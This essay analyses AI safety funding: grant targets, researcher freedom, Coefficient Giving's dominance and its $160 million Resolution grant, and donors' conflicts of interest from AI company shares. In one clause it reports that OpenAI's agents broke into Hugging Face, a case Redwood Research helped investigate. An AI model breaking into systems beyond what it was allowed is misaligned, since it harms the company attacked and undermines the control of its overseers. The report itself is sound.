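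Lewars agreed that funders should share indicators, and thought they should negotiate these with one another, since a grantee can hardly tell a funder to accept somebody else's targets. Sharing would save time, but it would also make the choice of targets matter more. A grantee that neglects something important will probably hear about it from at least one of six funders if they ask different questions, but possibly from none if all six use the same five targets.

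He goes too far in treating a refusal to set clear targets as "a huge red flag". A group with nothing to show may well refuse, but so may a strong researcher who has an offer from an AI company and doesn't want to spend time negotiating targets, or an honest one who doesn't yet know what the project will find. A donor who automatically rejects anyone who refuses may lose the best applicants and keep those who are good at writing targets.

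### The case for leaving researchers alone

The best evidence for looser control comes from medical research. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared biologists with two kinds of funding. The US National Institutes of Health mostly paid for specific projects over three to five years, and researchers who failed to win renewal lost the money. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private charity, chose people instead of projects, funded them for five years and let them change direction. Its first review was fairly lenient, and it gave anyone it dropped temporary funding to wind down their work.

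The three economists compared some 70 Howard Hughes investigators appointed in the mid-1990s with nearly 400 scientists who had won prestigious awards early in their careers but had ordinary government funding. They chose this group because Howard Hughes investigators are outstanding scientists, so comparing them with the average biologist would prove little. They gave more weight to the scientists whose earlier records most resembled the investigators', and looked at how each group's output changed over time.

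By their estimate, the Howard Hughes appointment raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39%, and the number among the most cited 1% by 96%. A scientist who would otherwise have written 100 papers, 5 of them in that top 1%, would write about 139 with the appointment, 10 of them in the top 1%. Appointed scientists also moved into new subjects more often and produced 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than any of their earlier work. Funders who practice hits-based giving hope for this pattern of more failures and more large successes.

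The study can't show that freedom caused all of this. The institute also gave its investigators more money and prestige, which attracts good students and perhaps citations. It may have noticed promise that the scientists' publication records didn't show. And the investigators had already proved themselves, unlike most first-time applicants for AI safety grants.

Still, short reviews might discourage ambitious work. Suppose a safe project has a 60% chance of a visible success each year and an ambitious one has a 15% chance. If renewal depends on a success in the first year, the ambitious project has an 85% chance of losing its grant, and the safe one has a 40% chance. If the funder waits five years, the chances of having no success to show fall to 44% and 1%. Yearly scoring doesn't have to work like a yearly renewal, since Lewars would keep funding a grantee that missed every target on difficult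 work. But this only helps if the grantee believes it, and a researcher who must report failures every year to the only large funder in the field may choose the safe project anyway.

Targets therefore suit advocacy better than open-ended research. A group that wants a particular bill to pass can name it in advance, and changing its goal halfway through is usually a bad sign. Researchers, however, are often right to change direction because of what they have found. A funder could still ask them to record a few forecasts for its own learning, and promise not to use these in renewal decisions for several years. AI safety donors who expect very powerful AI within five years will find it hard to wait that long, as the Howard Hughes Medical Institute did.

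## Coefficient Giving, the dominant funder, and its $160 million grant to Resolution

Coefficient Giving doubts it has five years to wait. The head of its AI grantmaking thinks transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, may arrive within a few years. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million for a new research organisation called Resolution, took six weeks from first conversation to confirmation.

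### How one funder came to provide most of the money

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, began working on AI safety in 2015, when few other philanthropists were interested. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that there were few obvious things to fund, so Open Philanthropy mostly paid for academic research, new institutions and training, and let grantees choose their own approach. One of its small early grants, according to Berger, was $250,000 in 2019 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. MATS now reports that 80% of its alumni work in AI safety and security.

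Coefficient dominates the field mainly because its donors are so rich. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, pays for most of its grants. Forbes India's *Change agents* put the foundation's assets at about $10 billion and Moskovitz's fortune at another $11 billion. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund looked like a second funder on this scale, but it collapsed within nine months. By October 2025 Coefficient was also advising more than 20 other donors on AI safety, so it influences donations that aren't counted in its own totals.

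### The technical grants of 2024

When one funder provides most of a field's money, a shortage of staff at that funder can leave some of the field's work unfunded. Late in 2024, someone reviewed Open Philanthropy's public grants and found only $28 million for technical AI safety that year. About two-thirds of it went to evaluations and benchmarks. Grants for all other technical work had fallen by about 80% since 2022.

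An Open Philanthropy grantmaker replied that the public list was incomplete and that many of the evaluation grants came from a single call for proposals. He also argued that evidence of dangerous capabilities can persuade people to adopt safeguards. The analysis left out most training programmes, which were funded from a different budget. Coefficient now says it committed a combined $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024.

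The analysis therefore understated what Open Philanthropy was doing, but Peter Favaloro, who made technical grants there, acknowledged that a shortage of technical grantmakers had held this work back. He added that his colleagues had looked for opportunities they were missing and found surprisingly few excellent projects ready for funding. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) also says that the organization was slow to see that better AI models had made technical safety research more valuable. Coefficient Giving was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund had already been making some grants in this area.

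Smaller funders can fill only part of such a gap. If one funder provides 70% of the money for a line of research and halves its giving, the others would have to give 117% more to keep the total the same.

### Researchers who choose what the funder likes

Open Philanthropy hired more technical grantmakers and in 2025 invited proposals for $40 million of technical grants. Open Philanthropy (2025) described 21 research areas, with a star beside its favourites and a dagger beside those for which it set a high bar. It encouraged applicants considering several areas to avoid those marked with a dagger and ideally choose a starred one.

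This saved applicants from guessing, and the Center for AI Policy would have welcomed the same clarity. But it also gave researchers a reason to drop their best idea. A researcher might have one idea that would do 10 units of good, in an area with a dagger, and another that would do 4 units, in an area with a star. If the chances of funding are 10% and 40%, the expected values are 1 and 1.6, so even a researcher who cares only about doing good should propose the weaker idea. This does no harm if Open Philanthropy is right about the areas, but if it is wrong, many researchers will make the same mistake at once.

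Critics say researchers also adapt to the funder's unwritten preferences. One described people doing technical work they expected to be useless because that was where the jobs were, but the evidence was two acquaintances who had burned out. Oliver Habryka complained in 2024 that Open Philanthropy had become so afraid of embarrassment that it avoided people who might say something strange or controversial. It never told them so, he said, but reduced their funding until they took the hint. Another critic, who worked on policy, said people close to Open Philanthropy felt pressure to check with others before speaking out, and that its circle criticised action much more readily than inaction.

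Habryka warned that he was partly speculating, and he doubted, without much confidence, that Redwood Research could still get money from Open Philanthropy. That guess turned out to be wrong. Redwood received $36 million in November 2025, and Coefficient's grantmakers have since recommended over $70 million more.

Luke Muehlhauser, who runs the funder's AI governance work, answered such complaints by saying that it had supported hundreds of people who disagreed with it on major points, including whether AI could cause a catastrophe at all. He said that outsiders cannot tell from a refusal why the funder refused, and that most of their guesses he had seen were wrong. A colleague collected examples of staff and grantees criticising AI companies in public. Berger and Oehlsen add that Open Philanthropy gave the top prize in an essay contest to a paper that strongly challenged the funder's views.

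These are good answers to the charge that Coefficient funds only people who agree with it. They don't settle whether grantees hold back, because nobody can list what people decided not to say. Criticising an AI company is also safer for a grantee than criticising Coefficient or Moskovitz. An independent, anonymous survey of current and former grantees would be better evidence than either side has offered.

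### When the donor withdrew from some areas

Open Philanthropy recommends grants, but Good Ventures decides whether to fund them. In 2024 Good Ventures decided to stop funding a handful of areas that made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and, by default, not to enter new ones. It also declined to start funding research on whether digital minds could matter morally. Open Philanthropy apologised to the affected grantees and called heavy reliance on one funder a structural risk.

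It did not publish a full list of the areas, although several readers asked for one. Habryka said the decision applied to whole organisations, so a group that did some work in an unwelcome area could lose the money for everything else it did. He said staff had confirmed this to him, with occasional exceptions for groups that did only a little such work. If so, a grantee considering a small project on digital minds had to weigh it against the possible loss of its entire budget.

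Moskovitz explained that besides providing the money for grants, he has to be able to defend them, and he was already anxious about retribution for his political donations. He preferred to leave a cause he was unsure about to a donor who felt strongly about it. When Habryka described how the decisions had affected people, Moskovitz accepted that they had discouraged some from speaking or acting freely. He said he had not intended this and promised to try to reduce it.

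Any donor is entitled to limits like these, and most have narrower ones, but they matter more here because so many groups have no other funder to turn to. Muehlhauser said that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He also said that other donors his team advised had millions of dollars available for such groups, and that good projects were scarcer than money. Still, someone deciding whether to start such a project would have to count on donors they had never met.

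Coefficient estimates that it can usually point other donors to AI safety grants that are roughly two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spends on AI safety. This advantage comes partly from these limits and partly from grantees' wish for a second source of money. Coefficient made the estimate in an appeal for more donors. In October 2025 Good Ventures relaxed its position, and it is now open to recommendations on digital minds and, case by case, on a wider range of right-of-centre policy work.

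### Faster decisions and larger grants

In 2026 Coefficient shortened its investigations. More than half of the grants over $20 million that it has ever made to reduce global catastrophic risks date from that year. It approved $10 million for the Fields Medal-winning mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after first speaking to him about an institute that would bring mathematicians into AI safety. It also renewed its support for Epoch AI with $68 million over three years.

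Coefficient Giving is in a hurry because it thinks there may be little time before AI becomes transformative, and because it expects new donors to arrive soon. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money today is more useful to them than the same sum in two years, and those that have already grown will be ready to use the new donors' money well.

Whether quick investigations are better depends on what happens when a grantmaker is wrong. For example, a grantmaker with 1,000 hours a year might be able to spend 100 hours on each of 10 proposals and judge 90% correctly, or 25 hours on each of 40 and judge 75% correctly. In this example, half the proposals are good, a good grant gains $1 million in value, and a bad one loses $1 million.

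| | Good grants made | Bad grants made | Net value if a bad grant loses $1M | Net value if a bad grant loses $3M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 careful investigations | 4.5 | 0.5 | $4M | $3M |
| 40 quick investigations | 15 | 5 | $10M | $0 |

Making grants quickly is much better than making them slowly if bad grants only waste money. But a quick grantmaker achieves nothing if bad grants do serious damage, for example by discrediting safety advocates in Congress or helping a company build dangerous AI sooner. Coefficient could therefore move fast on most alignment research and stay slow on lobbying and anything that might advance AI capabilities. It says it has cut steps especially for grants that are clearly above its bar, but a promising project can still do serious harm.

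### Why do good organisations still need money?

Coefficient says that staff time limits its impact more than anything else. In May 2026 it was trying to hire AI grantmakers and told candidates that each would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and perhaps more than $100 million. Hiring one person fewer would usually delay that money by another year. 80,000 Hours also warns that much of the new money may take years to reach projects. Its guide encourages readers to become grantmakers, and discloses that Coefficient is 80,000 Hours' main funder and the author's former employer.

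Scott Alexander found this hard to believe. He thought Palisade, Apollo, METR, MATS and Tarbell, all well-known organisations, could each use another $10 million well. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428* mentions that he was helping the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose grants that year. The fund's temporary assessors allocated millions of dollars after a month or two of part-time investigation. He argued that if choosing grants this way was easy, Coefficient could do it too, and if it was hard, the Survival and Flourishing Fund was probably doing harm and should stop.

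The team leader who had written the job appeal declined to discuss particular groups, but gave several reasons why an organisation that Coefficient likes might still lack money:

- It wants a second funder, and money from anyone else is scarcer.
- It could spend more usefully, but not usefully enough to meet Coefficient's standard.
- It has found a new use for money since its last grant, and Coefficient can't investigate every such claim every few months.
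- It is waiting for Coefficient to investigate a renewal.

He also said Coefficient sometimes has unfavorable private information about a group that other funders like. He said the new staff would spend most of their time starting projects, which takes far longer than answering applications.

The reply resolves much of the puzzle, because both funders can be right if the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants are good but Coefficient could do slightly more good by spending the same hours on something else. However, the last two reasons on the list partly support Alexander's point, because a trusted group in a queue needs very little new investigation. Coefficient could automatically give such groups a modest increase, say 20% a year, and study them properly when their turn came. One reader suggested that Coefficient tell the Survival and Flourishing Fund which reason applied to each applicant.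 That would take a few minutes per group and keep the smaller fund from mistaking a place in the queue for a rejection, though some grantees might not want Coefficient to discuss them.

### Finding a founder for the funder's own idea

When Coefficient's staff find a gap in the field, they increasingly outline an organisation to fill it and recruit someone to run it, instead of waiting for applications. They would like to see dozens of projects, including a credible public scorecard of AI companies. In September 2026, Coefficient opened a related call for founders, *Project Tailwind*. It offers up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, with more for exceptional teams, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*.

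This narrows the gap between the funder's aims and the grantee's. An applicant may make a favourite project sound closer to the funder's aims than it is, but a founder who agrees to build a scorecard is working on a task the funder chose. The funder can also seek out strong people who have good jobs at AI companies and would never have applied, which avoids the adverse selection that affects open calls. But the founder may care less about the project than someone who thought of it would. In Besley and Ghatak's model, people work less hard for a mission a donor has imposed on them.

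The larger problem is that a funder is less able to judge a project impartially when it designed the project itself. An applicant's proposal has to convince both the applicant and the grantmaker. If the idea came from the grantmaker, the founder may be the only person left to question it, and the offer of several million dollars gives the founder a reason not to.

In an invented example, 30% of new project ideas are sound. An outside reviewer approves 80% of the sound ideas and 20% of the others, so 63% of the approved ideas are sound. The person who thought of the ideas approves 95% of the sound ones and 70% of the others, so only 37% of the approved ideas are sound. The same bias will affect the renewal decision, since closing the project would mean admitting that the original idea was poor.

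Coefficient could restore some distance from the projects its staff designed by having someone from another team, or another funder, decide whether to renew their grants. The person who approves the first grant alongside the main investigator should not have helped design the project either. Founders should be free to change the plan once they know more than the person who wrote it.

### The Resolution grant

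Geoffrey Irving leads Resolution, originally called Sequent. It aims to use AI to speed up theoretical alignment research and to combine that research with rigorous experiments. Its founders believe that the best AI models can now make real progress in theory, and that academics and small nonprofits work too slowly to keep up with AI companies. Resolution plans to pay well above nonprofit salaries and to buy a lot of computing power, but not to train large models.

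The $160 million consists of a $108 million base and $52 million that depends on hiring success and computing needs. The base is more than seven times the total Open Philanthropy gave MIRI. The announcement doesn't say how many people Resolution has to hire, who judges its computing needs, or how many years the money should last.

The conditions protect Coefficient from paying for an organisation that fails to grow. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Resolution can't hire enough good people, and that the extra $52 million would then do only a fifth as much good there as elsewhere. Holding the money back until Coefficient knows how hiring went would save it about $17 million on average, without anyone having to judge the research. Successful hiring is also weak evidence of quality, because good researchers have other offers and will look hard at Resolution's plans before they leave a secure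 job.

Coefficient could have set other conditions, but none would answer the question a donor cares about most. The table compares the grant's two conditions with two of these alternatives.

| Condition | What it can verify | What it leaves unverified |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring (in the grant) | Resolution can attract staff and has a use for their salaries | Whether they are the right people working on the right problem |
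| Computing needs (in the grant) | Researchers have experiments or automated reasoning to run | Whether these are worth running |
| Proofs that a computer has checked (hypothetical) | The theorems follow from their assumptions | Whether the assumptions hold for real AI systems |
| Use of the results by AI companies (hypothetical) | Somebody finds the work useful | Whether it makes the models safer or only easier to sell |

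Resolution says that theory offers more ways to check whether an answer is right than experiments aimed at a higher score. That is true of proofs, but MIRI's reviewers could also check proofs and still disagreed about whether the theorems mattered for AI risk. Resolution's reviewers might disagree in the same way. Resolution also hopes to find evidence of why alignment is hard, if it is. Such evidence would rightly count as a success, so a funder can't tell from a lack of solutions whether the research has failed.

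Conditions on hiring and computing can also distort what a grantee does, depending on how the funder writes them. If all $52 million arrived when Resolution reached 40 researchers, a team of 36 would gain $13 million for each of its last four hires and would be tempted to hire weak candidates. If each of the 40 researchers released $1.3 million instead, and a researcher with computing power cost about that much, the team would gain no money from a weak hire. Spending on computing power is harder to control because an AI system can use up almost any budget by working on more problems for longer, and Resolution's own staff know best whether the extra work is useful.

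Even so, Coefficient was probably right not to tie the money to papers or theorems. A laboratory that had to prove a set number of theorems to get paid would choose easy ones. Coefficient could add independent reviews at fixed dates, with some reviewers who are sceptical of the whole approach. A $500,000 review would use 0.3% of the grant. Each review should cover a random sample of Resolution's work as well as the results Resolution is proudest of.

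The base includes a small regranting budget, which Resolution will use to support good alignment research elsewhere and to help pay for shared services it relies on. Its researchers may recognise promising work that Coefficient's staff would miss. But the money still comes from Coefficient, so the field doesn't gain a second funder. Outside researchers who hope for a regrant may also hesitate to criticise Resolution's work.

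Coefficient is currently Resolution's only funder. Resolution wants to raise larger sums from several sources once it has shown success. Until then it would struggle to replace the money if Coefficient withdrew, which gives Coefficient more influence over it than Open Philanthropy had over OpenAI. The grant is also so large and public that Coefficient's grantmakers may find it hard to accept a disappointing review. Manifund has already used the $160 million to value its own early grants to Timaeus, which became part of Resolution, so Manifund's record now also depends on Coefficient's judgement.

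### A limit on one funder's share

Many of Coefficient's best grantees want only a minority of their money to come from one source. When a grantee reaches its limit, other donors have unusual leverage. If the limit is half of its budget, each dollar from another donor lets it accept another dollar from Coefficient, and if the limit is one-third, another 50 cents. Coefficient has sometimes made this explicit by offering to match other donors' gifts one for one.

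Without a limit, the opposite can happen. If Coefficient covers whatever a group still needs, a $10,000 gift from someone else reduces Coefficient's grant by $10,000, and the group has no more than before. A donor who wants to help a particular group should therefore ask whether it limits Coefficient's share and has reached that limit.

The field as a whole can't meet such a limit yet. By Manifund's figures, funders other than Coefficient gave about $161 million in 2025. If every grantee had insisted on getting at least half of its money from other funders, Coefficient could have given only about $161 million of its $409 million. In 2026, the other funders are expected to give about $850 million and Coefficient $1 billion, but some of the $850 million is also Moskovitz's money.

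A strict limit might therefore have kept useful money from good projects, and Coefficient sensibly makes exceptions. For a new organisation like Resolution, Coefficient could reduce the danger by promising a final year of funding even if it decides not to renew. The group could then refuse a bad suggestion without facing immediate layoffs. In policy work, it also matters who the second funder is. Coefficient says that right-of-centre groups do better with recognisably right-of-centre donors, and European groups with European ones.

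### Donors who own shares in AI companies

The second funders may be people who work at Anthropic. Its co-founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and many employees have also become rich. *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026) notes that Anthropic had sold shares to the public by late November. Berger told Smith that if donors spend a tenth of the expected new wealth each year, American philanthropy would gain roughly $40 billion a year, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Only part of that would go to AI safety, and Berger says he has basically no idea how much will come through Coefficient.

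Many of the groups that want this money assess Anthropic or propose laws that would restrict it. If they get it, a damaging report could make their own donors poorer, which is also true of an evaluator funded by the OpenAI Foundation. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that Redwood Research, which helped investigate how OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face, relies on Coefficient's money. She argues that independent scrutiny of AI companies is coming to depend on what those companies are worth.

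Coefficient's main donors have faced a smaller version of this problem. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and by November 2025 the stake was worth about $500 million. Forbes India reports that the couple had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle early that year, so that any large profit would go to philanthropy and nobody would suspect a conflict of interest. They own no part of OpenAI. The stake was about 2% of the couple's wealth, so a 10% fall in Anthropic's value would have cost them about 0.2% of their wealth. An employee with 90% of their savings in Anthropic shares would have lost 9% of those savings.

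A donor who cares about charity still has a reason to want a high share price, even after giving up personal profit by donating the shares. If a co-founder has $1 billion in shares and has pledged 80% of them, a 10% fall in the price costs the co-founder $20 million and charity $80 million. The co-founder could sincerely believe that a damaging report about Anthropic would lead to deaths by leaving less money to spend on malaria. They may also sincerely agree with Anthropic's approach to safety and prefer groups that think the same way. Some people in effective altruism fear that the new money will go to technical research that helps companies look responsible in preference to campaigns to stop them.

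Coefficient is close to Anthropic. Smith calls it a favourite of Anthropic's executives, and Holden Karnofsky, who once led it, is married to one of the company's founders. Berger told Smith that Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation" and has no personal stake in the quarrel between Anthropic and OpenAI. But its staff now hope to advise donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic, so it has a reason to avoid offending those donors.

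Safety funding could also fall if AI shares crash. Chen asks how likely the leading companies are to lose about 80% of their value within two years, and one person he consulted thought the chance was above 10%. A safety group that got 60% of its income from people with AI shares would lose 48% of its budget if they cut their gifts in proportion. Chen suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz also have a lot of money in AI, so several funders could have less to give at the same time. Another of his commenters replied that safety money would matter less after a crash. That may be true if AI progress has stalled, but the crash might also follow a serious accident, when independent investigators would have the most to do.

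New donors may also leave the field as concentrated as it was. In *The Flood*, Leicht warns that only a handful of AI safety groups in Washington could absorb large political gifts, that most of them think alike about tactics, and that they have every reason to protect their position. He adds that too much visible money from one source could provoke opponents. He would rather build a wider range of groups before the money arrives.

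Donors can reduce the conflict themselves. Once they are free to sell their shares, they can diversify before giving, so that their budget no longer depends on one company. They can also give several years of funding upfront to groups that evaluate AI companies, so that those groups don't fear losing it over one harsh report. Astralis refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, but few groups can afford to. Donors could also pool their money and let somebody else choose the grantees, so that no group knows whose shares its report would affect. Coefficient has the most experience choosing grantees, but every donor who relies on it to choose makes the field more dependent on it.
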